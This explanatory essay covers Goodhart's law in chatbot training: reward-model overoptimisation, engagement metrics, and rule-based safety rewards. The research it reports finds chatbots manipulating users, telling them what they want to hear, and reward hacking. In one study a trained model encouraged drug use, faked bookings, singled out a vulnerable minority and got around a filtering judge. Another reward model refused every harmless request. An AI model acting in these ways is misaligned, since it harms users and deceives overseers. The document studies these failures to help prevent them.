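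*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, compares the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation. Developers can correct for the regressional variant fairly well with statistics, because they have data from the relevant range and can use it to discount high scores. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply only once the system is operating at scale.

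### Causes and adversaries

Users who have been helped often leave a thumbs-up. A chatbot that ends every reply by asking for a thumbs-up will probably get more of them without helping users any better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *metric manipulation*, the simplest form of causal Goodhart. It doesn't require noise, extreme values or a misunderstanding of the statistics. Approval was correlated with help because help led to approval, but asking for approval can increase it directly.

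Gao and colleagues use the term "causal Goodhart" more loosely. In their example, informative answers are both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length, and selecting for length then yields longer answers that are no more informative. Manheim and Garrabrant treat choosing among existing answers as only a worse case of regressional or extremal Goodhart, and reserve the causal kind for cases where somebody intervenes. This distinction between selection and intervention is rather hard to apply to training, which starts by selecting among replies the model already gives but, after enough updates, leads the model to write replies it would rarely have written before.

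Adversarial Goodhart requires another party. If a company trains on thumbs-up ratings, a marketing firm could open a thousand accounts and approve every reply that mentions its client's product. Ratings would then favour the product, even if they had been a reasonable guide before. The company can also create its own adversaries by offering incentives. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. A product team whose bonus depends on the composite score has some reason to look for replies that raise it with little effort.

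*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a critique of an earlier version of this classification, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use and that "regressional" describes something the original law wasn't about. The second objection seems fair, because Goodhart was talking about a relationship that collapses when it is used for control, whereas in the normal example the relationship holds and the score only overstates the gains. The regressional variant is still worth separating from the others, because a developer who sees scores rise faster than real quality needs to know whether to discount the scores or stop optimising.

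### What the score leaves out

A composite score can also fail because it omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a world in which people value several attributes but the proxy counts only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, and limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. Under these assumptions, optimisation that runs to completion drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, because reducing those attributes frees resources for the ones the proxy counts.

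Suppose each reply has 10 units of effort to divide between warmth and candour, and its true value is the square root of the warmth plus the square root of the candour. The score counts only warmth. A chatbot that starts with 2 units of warmth and 8 of candour has a true value of 4.24. As optimisation shifts effort into warmth, the true value first rises, reaching 4.47 at 5 units each. It then falls to 3.16 when all the effort goes into warmth, which is below where it started, even though the score has risen throughout. If true value were the sum of the logarithms instead, it would fall without limit as candour approached zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give general conditions under which the loss is unbounded.

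The result assumes that the attributes compete with one another and that the optimiser pushes the score as high as it can go. A badly organised reply can often become clearer, safer and more pleasant at once, and while such improvements remain, optimising one attribute need not hurt the rest. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, records a reviewer's doubt about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. For chatbots, these assumptions probably hold best where the user's time is the scarce resource, because an extra hour of conversation takes time from something else, such as sleep.

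*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an incomplete proxy can be safe to optimise. It calls a proxy *unhackable* if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected value of the true reward. Its main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose among replies at random. Within this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two is constant and so gives every policy the same value.

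A score that ranks individual replies correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three replies have true values of 1, 0.6 and 0, and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, so the score ranks them correctly. A policy that always sends the middle reply has a true value of 0.6 and a score of 0.5. A policy that sends the best reply 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time has a true value of 0.55 and a score of 0.55. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the score but makes users worse off. The theorem generalises this example. A policy's expected true value and expected score are both linear functions of its probabilities, and unless two linear functions increase in the same direction, some change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other.

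Skalse and colleagues show that a harmful step exists, but not that training will take it. In the example, a company that fully optimised the score would always send the best reply and do no harm. When the choice is among a finite set of policies, such as ten candidate versions of a chatbot, useful unhackable proxies exist. Unhackability rules out every bad move, but a developer can do without it if the bad moves are unlikely or small.

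### The OpenAI experiments of 2022

Before 2022, researchers had often seen true quality rise and then fall as a model was optimised against a learned reward, but nobody had measured the effect carefully because each measurement required thousands of fresh human judgements. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

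The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score R in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n selection they found

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setting. The coefficient α gives the early gains, and β determines how quickly they wear off. The best-of-n gains peak at half the distance at which they vanish, and the reinforcement learning gains at about 37% of it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where it has an infinite slope, as the researchers acknowledge.

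For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most about ln n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues used this value, so the formula's gain can be calculated from the number of drafts. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best of 4 drafts gains 0.64, and the gain peaks at 1.00 with the best of about 150. The best of 60,000 gains 0.66, hardly more than the best of 4. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with at most 1,000 drafts, then tested it with up to 60,000, and it predicted the gold scores well.

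"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the loss captured by α mainly to regressional Goodhart and the fall captured by β mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and a smaller fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial model.

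Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between what annotators prefer and what helps users. If annotators like flattery, the gold model rewards it, and the gold score can keep rising while users get worse advice. Further optimisation may therefore start to make real chatbots worse for users earlier than such a curve suggests.

### Other curves

The rise and fall is common but far from universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often it happens in small simulated worlds, such as a grid where an agent has to reach a corner. They drew a true reward at random, blended it step by step with another random reward to get ten proxies of decreasing accuracy, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure, up to the maximum. The true reward ended below an earlier peak in 19.3% of experiments. Because the worlds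 and rewards were random, this figure is weak evidence of how often the same drop would occur in chatbots.

Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why optimising a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it. They represent each policy as a point in a many-sided solid, with coordinates that record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Each reward increases fastest in a particular direction. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction almost always improves both at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and must move along it towards the corner that is best for the proxy, which may reduce the true reward. If the proxy is accurate enough, the same corner is best for both rewards and this reduction does not occur.

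Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are much more pessimistic. They argue that errors in specifying and learning an objective are inevitable, that outcomes are good only when these errors meet narrow conditions, and that strong Goodhart is therefore plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. They also argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument about the breaking point is convincing, since even the OpenAI formula requires measurements of the true reward to fit α and β. Their claim about the default is weaker, because it assumes that errors are unlikely to be benign unless shown otherwise, and the experimental evidence so far is more mixed than that.

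Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models make the problem worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that they do, because evaluators compress complicated human aims into simple scores and stronger models are better at finding the resulting blind spots. Gao and colleagues found no such effect when they compared two model sizes at OpenAI, but both models were tiny by today's standards, and they thought them too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that their curves might stop holding once models could. Wang and colleagues now list manipulating judges and rewriting tests among the known forms of reward hacking, so the 2022 curves are probably a poor guide to the worst that a current model could do.

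In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (September 2026), Wahi asks whether it matters how a developer optimises a score, comparing training a model's weights, selecting among its replies and rewriting the instructions in its prompt. The paper reports no new experiments on language models, but it draws on published cases. In one, an automatic prompt revision raised the pass rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, without retraining, by adopting the vocabulary of the model that judged them. The system's precision at finding defects stayed the same. The loss was wasted effort and a false impression of progress.

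Wahi also calculates an example with five possible outputs, whose average true reward is 0.31 before any optimisation. In one version, the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs. Best-of-n selection then raises true reward to 0.68 at n = 8, but true reward falls to 0.29 by n = 100 and approaches 0.10 as n becomes very large. True reward also rises and then falls under simulated training. The simulated prompt changes, which Wahi restricts to a limited range, stop at a true reward of 0.60, before they can do much damage.

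In the other version, the proxy overrates a poor output that already makes up half of what the system produces. All three methods then go wrong. Selection and training increasingly favour that output, so true reward falls from its base level. The limited prompt changes end at 0.04, so staying close to the original system does not protect against an exploit the system already produces. Wahi cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found four possible shapes for best-of-n and similar methods: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A proxy that differs from the true reward only by a constant always gives steady improvement, because it ranks everything correctly.

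The effect of optimising a chatbot's score therefore depends largely on how common overrated replies are beforehand. Bizarre strings that fool the safety classifier are rare, and a company that picks the best of four drafts may never encounter one. But if the score overrates agreement with the user, which is common, even mild selection will favour many such replies, and there may be no initial period of improvement.

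## What engagement signals measure and how chatbots learn to raise them

Engagement signals measure use or approval, such as conversation length or a thumbs-up. Companies like them because users supply them for free and in large numbers, whereas annotators have to be paid. Each signal tends to rise when a chatbot gives people something they value, but it also rises for other reasons, such as flattery.

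### Five signals

Conversation length is usually the number of messages a user sends in one session. People keep talking when they are interested and leave when they are bored, so length is a reasonable first guess at whether they like the replies. But they also keep talking because the chatbot misunderstood them and they have to explain again, because every reply ends in a question, or because it is late at night and they have nobody else to talk to. A quick, complete answer shortens the conversation. Slow servers do too. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a study of the companion app Chai by its developer, reports that adding a one-second delay shortened the average conversation by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened it by 6%.

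The usual measure of return visits is *retention*. Day-30 retention, for example, is the share of new users who chat with the bot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. Few people come back for a month to something that gives them nothing, and a single clever line is unlikely to bring them back. But notifications, habit, loneliness and unsolved problems also bring people back, so a chatbot that helps someone find a good therapist in the first week may lose a user. Retention is also slow and expensive to measure, because the company has to keep each group on the same version for the whole period.

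Many apps have a button that regenerates a reply, and pressing it usually means that the user disliked the reply. A low regeneration rate therefore suggests decent replies, but it can also mean that users don't know about the button or leave instead of pressing it. Someone who wants the chatbot to approve of a plan can keep pressing until it does, rejecting each reply that disagrees with her.

A star rating is a deliberate judgement, so it is more direct evidence of what a user thinks of a reply than the length of the conversation. Chai asks users to rate about one reply in twenty from one to four stars. Only users who choose to answer are counted, and 84% of the ratings were four stars, so they barely distinguish a good reply from an excellent one. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on these ratings. A model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened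 conversations by about 10%, while one that predicted four stars had no clear effect (1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points).

A thumbs-up takes even less effort, and users often give it straight after the reply, before they have acted on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why a thumbs-up can reward the wrong thing. People like having their views confirmed, and bad consequences may take a long time to appear. Users often can't see what the chatbot did, so an assistant that falsely reports a successful booking can get a thumbs-up long before the user discovers the booking doesn't exist. Some users may also deliberately approve of harmful replies to encourage more of them.

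### Chai's reward model

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine and colleagues set out to make these chatbots as engaging as possible, and were unusually open about their method. They started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels and other literature, because training on ordinary dialogue had made the model bland.

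The labels for the reward model came from the app's own logs. In the main version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, the setting that worked best, the last two replies of a conversation were labeled 0 and all earlier ones 1. A reward model based on GPT-2, a small and by then old language model, learned to predict the label from the recent conversation. The app then generated four drafts of each reply and used these predictions to choose the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n selection.

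Every conversation ends, so under this scheme every conversation supplies examples of supposedly unengaging replies. If a chatbot tells a man who has been awake for two nights to go to bed, and he goes, the advice gets the same label as a reply so dull that a user closed the app, and a reward model can't learn the difference from the labels.

The company A/B tested a chatbot with each new reward model against the same chatbot without one, typically for twelve hours, and compared conversation lengths. Versions that beat the previous best went on to a thirty-day retention test with groups of at least 10,000 new users. According to the paper's abstract, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70%. But the paper is a rather unfinished draft, and the largest increase in its body is about 54%, part of which came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. Either increase is large for a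 method that only chooses among candidate replies.

Conversation length kept rising as the developers optimised harder. Training the reward model on ten times as much data added about 11 percentage points, and making the model ten times larger added about 5. Choosing among sixteen drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but the company stayed with four because of cost and delay. Chai's study had no equivalent of the gold score in the OpenAI experiments of 2022, so it could not show whether the replies were getting worse for users.

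One experiment compared three labels over thirty days. The table shows the change that each reward model produced relative to having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

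These are relative changes. If 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, an increase of 30.3% means about 13 were.

The table doesn't really support the abstract's claim that longer conversations translate into higher retention. The label that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least. Chai's normal procedure would probably have discarded the reward model that predicted regeneration before any retention test, because a 3.6% gain in conversation length would rarely beat the previous best. Yet that model raised retention about twice as much as the one that predicted continuation. Conversation length is therefore a flawed proxy for retention, whether or not retention is good for users.

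Combining the two labels gave the best retention, although the lead over the regeneration label alone is about the size of the margin of error. Designers of composite scores hope for roughly this result, since a reply that keeps someone typing in frustration may well fail the regeneration test. But the system that Irvine and colleagues describe had no safety component, and both its reward and its A/B tests measured only engagement. A chatbot that encouraged a user's eating disorder and kept her coming back would have counted as a success on both labels.

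### Replies to a goodbye

A company can lengthen conversations by making them better or making them harder to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, examines how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A script based on GPT-4o held 200 conversations with each app, sending a farewell after four exchanges. Two of the researchers marked the replies that put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for example by sounding hurt or hinting at a secret.

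Across five of the apps, 37% of replies did this on average, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, never did. An outside audit can't show where the behaviour comes from. A company might have trained for it or written it into the chatbot's instructions, or the model might have picked it up from romantic fiction.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion bot for fifteen minutes, told them to send a farewell, and randomly varied the bot's answer. When the bot simply said goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages on average. When it said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four kinds of pressure also worked, though less well. Because the participants said goodbye on instruction,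 they may have been more willing to stay than people who had their own reason to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they had felt when the bot answered, and found that curiosity and anger explained the longer conversations while enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving. Some wrote back only to complain or to be polite. A measure of conversation length counts all of these messages as engagement. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment with 1,160 people. Among those who had chatted for fifteen minutes, a reply promising one more thing raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

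Retention may correct this only in part, because not every manipulative reply makes people want to leave. In a further experiment, participants read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to abandon the app. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye and 74 when the bot pretended to grab the user's arm. When the bot promised one more thing, it was 43, about the same as after a neutral goodbye. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app, but they suggest that adding retention to a composite score would penalise the crude tactics and miss the promise of one more thing, which was the most effective tactic.

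A developer wouldn't have to intend any of this. Suppose one draft in ten contains a hook of this kind, and a reward model trained on the logs always ranks those drafts first because hooks keep people talking. A chatbot that sends the highest-ranked of four drafts would then use a hook 34% of the time. With sixteen drafts, it would use one 81% of the time.

### Flattery and ratings

The equivalent problem for ratings is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested how common sycophancy is when people ask chatbots for personal advice. The 11 models tested endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved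 badly, choosing only posts where the community had decided that they did. The models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

The Decoder, a news site, describes a typical case. Somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was all right. The top human answer explained that people are supposed to take their rubbish home from such a park. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

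Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, to measure how chatbot sycophancy affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who got a sycophantic version rated themselves 25% more in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things, than those who got a critical one. The effects were larger in the experiments with invented scenarios. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had seen critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had seen sycophantic advice.

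Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. If people rate and return to real products in the same way, star ratings, thumbs-up and retention could all reward the same bad advice. Combining them in a composite score would offer little protection against it.

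The comparison exaggerates the preference for flattery somewhat. According to the study's preprint, which has the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They didn't include a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. So the experiment shows that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that tells them off. A tactful chatbot that explained the other person's point of view might lose far fewer points, or none. The researchers also didn't observe whether participants came back.

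Asking users better questions may not solve the problem either. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the sycophantic chatbot objective or fair, about as often as other participants said this of the critical one. The version of GPT-4o in the study predates the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT notorious for flattery, so that update can't explain the sycophancy in the commercial models.

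### Training on simulated approval

Preferences like these matter more once a company trains on them. Williams and colleagues trained a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. It chatted with other language models, which played the users and approved or disapproved of its replies. The researchers then used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the cycle with the updated model.

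There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved if they got it.
- In booking chats, the model's booking tool failed, and users who could not see this gave worse feedback if the model admitted it.
- In advice chats, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and tended to give better feedback later if they went ahead and enjoyed it.
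- In political chats, users revealed an opinion and approved of agreement.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, report bookings it hadn't made, leave out the risks of harmful choices and agree with extreme opinions. This is not very surprising by itself, because the researchers had built environments in which bad replies would earn approval, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. A more interesting question is whether the model would still learn this behavior if only a minority of users rewarded it.

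To test this, they divided the users in the therapy chats into two groups. Most gave feedback that favoured sensible advice, but some approved of encouragement to do harm. The model also saw a short description of each user, with hints that those in the second group were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when 2% of users were in this group, the model learned to encourage them to do harm while giving everybody else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something set the two groups apart.

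Training a chatbot to maximize average approval can teach it to treat even a small minority of users differently. In an invented example, most users approve of sensible advice 80% of the time and of encouragement 10% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of sensible advice 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone sensible advice earns an approval rate of 78.8%, and encouraging everyone earns 11.6%. The highest rate, 80.2%, comes from encouraging the vulnerable users and giving everyone else sensible advice. A model that could not tell the groups apart would learn to give everyone sensible advice, because the majority prefers it. Once the model can tell them apart, encouraging the vulnerable users raises the average without lowering approval among the rest, however few vulnerable users there are. The same reasoning applies to any chatbot that can infer something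 about the user from a profile, a stored memory or the way she writes.

As the first of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy chats, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data, probably because general examples of refusing harmful requests don't contradict what the model has learned about a certain kind of user. The extra safety training did improve the model's results on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so it looked safer than it was. Even without the extra training, these tests were poor at detecting the problem, since a model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same on them as the original model.

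The other remedy used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove conversations from the training data if the chatbot's behaviour seemed harmful. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political chats, the judge recognised most of the bad replies, yet the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline replies that had passed. In the booking chats, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned instead to talk users out of booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This was harder for the judge to recognise as a problem, and users might never question the advice, though they would soon have discovered a lie about a booking.

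The experiments used a language model to simulate users, and real people may reward bad behaviour less consistently. The chatbot models were also small, although the researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that a chatbot can learn to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if those users' feedback rewards harmful replies, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

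### Heavy use and wellbeing

If engagement signals often reward bad replies, one would expect heavy users to be worse off. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for this among 981 people over four weeks. The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

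People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. The study can't show that the extra use harmed them, because the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use. Lonely people may well turn to a chatbot more often, or something else, such as losing a job, may make people both lonelier and freer to chat. Comparing people with their own earlier answers helps a little, but someone whose life gets worse during the month may use the chatbot more for that reason.

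Random assignment allows conclusions about cause, but in the revised version of the study, neither the type of chatbot nor the topic had a significant effect on the outcomes. There may have been no effect, or one too small to detect in a month of short daily chats. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT was good or bad for people overall.

The design did affect time spent. People with the expressive voice used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. An A/B test based on time spent would have favored the expressive voice by a wide margin, but Fang and colleagues' wellbeing measures gave no clear reason to prefer either version. Talking may simply take longer than reading, in which case the extra minutes needn't be good or bad for anyone.

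### When a return visit shows value

A defender of engagement signals could reasonably say that this reading of the evidence is too suspicious of users. Using a chatbot is voluntary, so someone who returns day after day has repeatedly decided that it is worth her time, and she probably has more information about her own life than a safety classifier does. Irvine and colleagues rely on a version of this argument when they assume that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk for longer and come back more often. Entertainment is also a real benefit, and De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which AI companions made people less lonely.

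The argument is strongest for return visits and weakest for extra messages after a goodbye, when the user has just said she wants to leave. But even return visits look the same in the logs whether they come from usefulness or compulsion. To tell the two apart, a company needs other evidence, some of which is easy to collect. It can look at what people come back for, since a user who returns with a new question after finishing her tax form is more likely to be finding the chatbot useful than one who asks for the same reassurance every night. It can also ask people the next day whether they are glad they spent the time, once the curiosity or anger of the moment has had a chance to fade.

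Experiments would be more convincing. Researchers could ask a random selection of regular users to stop for a month, then compare their sleep, loneliness and time with friends to those of users who carried on. If those who stopped were worse off at the end, using the chatbot was probably doing them good. The break would have to outlast any withdrawal, since people can strongly miss a bad habit for the first week.

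When a company decides whether to release a new version of a chatbot, the relevant visits are the extra ones that the version causes. These may come mainly from flattery or unfinished stories even if most visits to the chatbot are useful. An A/B test can check this if it measures how users are doing as well as how often they return. Higher retention is plausibly a good sign if users also finish more of what they came to do, but if nothing else improves, the company has little reason to think the new version has helped anyone.

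## What safety signals measure and what they miss

Users produce most engagement signals just by using a chatbot, but safety signals take deliberate work. A harmful reply may please the person it harms, so the company has to decide in advance what counts as harm, collect or invent examples, and build a model to detect it. The resulting score is that model's estimate of how well a reply complies with the company's policy, so it misses any harm that the policy doesn't cover or the model doesn't detect.

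The crudest safety signals count words. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes the safety checks at Chai, a companion app that left safety out of its engagement rewards. Before releasing a new chatbot character, Chai has it continue thousands of logged conversations, runs a classifier on its replies, and discards the character if they don't look safe enough. To track the whole platform, the company calculates the share of all words in a day's conversations that appear in a dictionary of terms for hate speech, self-harm, sex and violence. This share fell after several updates, and Lu and colleagues conclude that their model is safe to deploy, although they call the number a proxy. But a chatbot could praise a user's starvation diet without using any word in the dictionary. The count also includes users' words, so the platform looks less safe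 when a user writes about wanting to hurt herself and safer if the chatbot changes the subject.

### Turning a policy into a score

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a much finer signal that OpenAI built, starting from two policies. A content policy defines which requests are unsafe, and a behaviour policy sets out how the chatbot should respond to each kind of request. The chatbot should comply with harmless requests and briefly refuse to help with crimes. If a user asks for ways to hurt herself, it should decline but acknowledge how she feels.

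The researchers then split the behaviour policy into *propositions*, yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A language model called the grader judges each proposition, and its probability of answering "yes" is used as a score between 0 and 1. Mu and colleagues did this because language models judge one narrow question more accurately than a whole policy. The grader still has to be a good model. Their largest grader matched the researchers' own labels 93.6% of the time, but their smallest matched only 43.8%, less than the 50% expected from random guessing.

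Each proposition's number φ has a weight w, and the training program adds the weighted sum to an ordinary reward for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Rule-Based Rewards are therefore a composite score, but nobody has to guess the weights. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four replies of known quality. If the prompt called for a refusal, these were a good refusal, two flawed ones (preachy or incoherent, for example) and a reply that supplied the forbidden content. For each pair of replies that the policy ranks differently, the penalty is

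max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

where R is the total reward. The penalty is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point, and a program adjusts the weights to make the average penalty small.

Suppose the helpfulness reward gives 3 points to bomb-making instructions and 1 point to a polite refusal. The only proposition is "contains forbidden content", and the grader gives it 0.95 for the instructions and 0.05 for the refusal. The penalty disappears when 1 + (3 + 0.95w) − (1 + 0.05w) is at most zero, so the weight w has to be −3.33 or lower. If the gap in helpfulness reward were 5 points instead of 2, w would have to be −6.67 or lower. A developer could easily get this wrong by intuition. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, the chatbot generally refused more harmless requests than it did with fitted weights, though it was sometimes safer.

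### Results, and the case for rules

The researchers compared three models of about the size of GPT-4. One had only helpfulness training, one also learned from human rankings of replies to safety-related prompts, and one was trained with Rule-Based Rewards.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content, mixed prompts | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) | Replies without forbidden content, unsafe prompts |
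|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 96.0% |

The paper's headline result is the combined score, the harmonic mean of the two columns before it. This score is an odd measure of safety, since it ranks the model with no safety training above the one that never produced forbidden content in the mixed test. It counts a needless refusal as about as bad as a dangerous answer. Every model also looks safer in the mixed test because 283 of the 353 prompts were harmless. The last column covers 790 real prompts that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. The model trained on human data was clearly the safest on these, and two other classifiers put the three models in the same order. The combined score hides that Rule-Based Rewards gave up a little safety for far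 fewer needless refusals, which may well be a good trade.

The stronger case for rules is that they are easier to correct and inspect. When annotators ranked replies to people who mentioned self-harm, some favoured replies with the number of an American suicide hotline, which is useless to someone in another country. To correct that in human data, a company has to relabel old comparisons or buy new ones. With rules, a developer rewrites a proposition, checks the grader on a few hundred examples and refits the weights. The refitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Mu and colleagues labelled only 518 replies by hand. If a chatbot starts lecturing its users, a developer can also check whether the grader is missing judgmental language or the weight on it is too small, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons gives only a single number.

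The chatbot still needs retraining after each correction. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. It also acknowledges that letting a model do the judging reduces human oversight and may amplify the model's biases. Rules work best where people can state clearly what they want, so they are better suited to checking whether a reply contains an apology than whether it leaves the user better off.

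### Rules of unequal reliability

To fit weights in this way, a developer needs replies in a known order. Li and colleagues avoid this requirement by giving less weight to rules with widely scattered ratings, which tend to be less accurate. They make each rule's weight proportional to

e^(−H/τ)

where H is the entropy of the rule's ratings and τ, normally 2, controls how strongly scatter counts. Two rules with entropies of 1 and 2 get weights of about 0.62 and 0.38. A very large τ makes the weights equal, and a very small one gives nearly all the weight to the least scattered rule.

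On a standard test of safety judgements, this method picked the better of two replies 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 84.2% for random ones. With a different base model, it scored 83.1%, compared with 77.7% for equal weights. These gains are useful and take almost no computation. However, Li and colleagues tested the score only on existing pairs of replies, so the gains might not hold when a chatbot is trained against it.

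Low scatter can also be misleading. A rule that rates every reply 0.9 has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it can't distinguish safe replies from unsafe ones. This leaves less weight for the rules that can. If the team then combines the safety score with an engagement score at fixed weights, differences in safety affect the combined score less.

A rule that is hard to grade reliably can still be important. For example, a grader may rate subtle encouragement of self-harm inconsistently because it is hard to recognise. Giving that rule less weight makes the total score more accurate on average, but also less sensitive to failures that could lead to someone's death. Rewriting the rule or finding a better grader would be better.

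### Scoring well without being safer

The easiest way for a chatbot to get a high safety score is to refuse. Mu and colleagues' first model trained on human safety data got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in their test. Annotators had rated many good refusals, but only a third of the harmless prompts in the data came with an example of a bad refusal. The reward model therefore learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers, even though safety examples made up only 1% of its training data. The researchers had to add bad refusals by hand to get a usable model for comparison.

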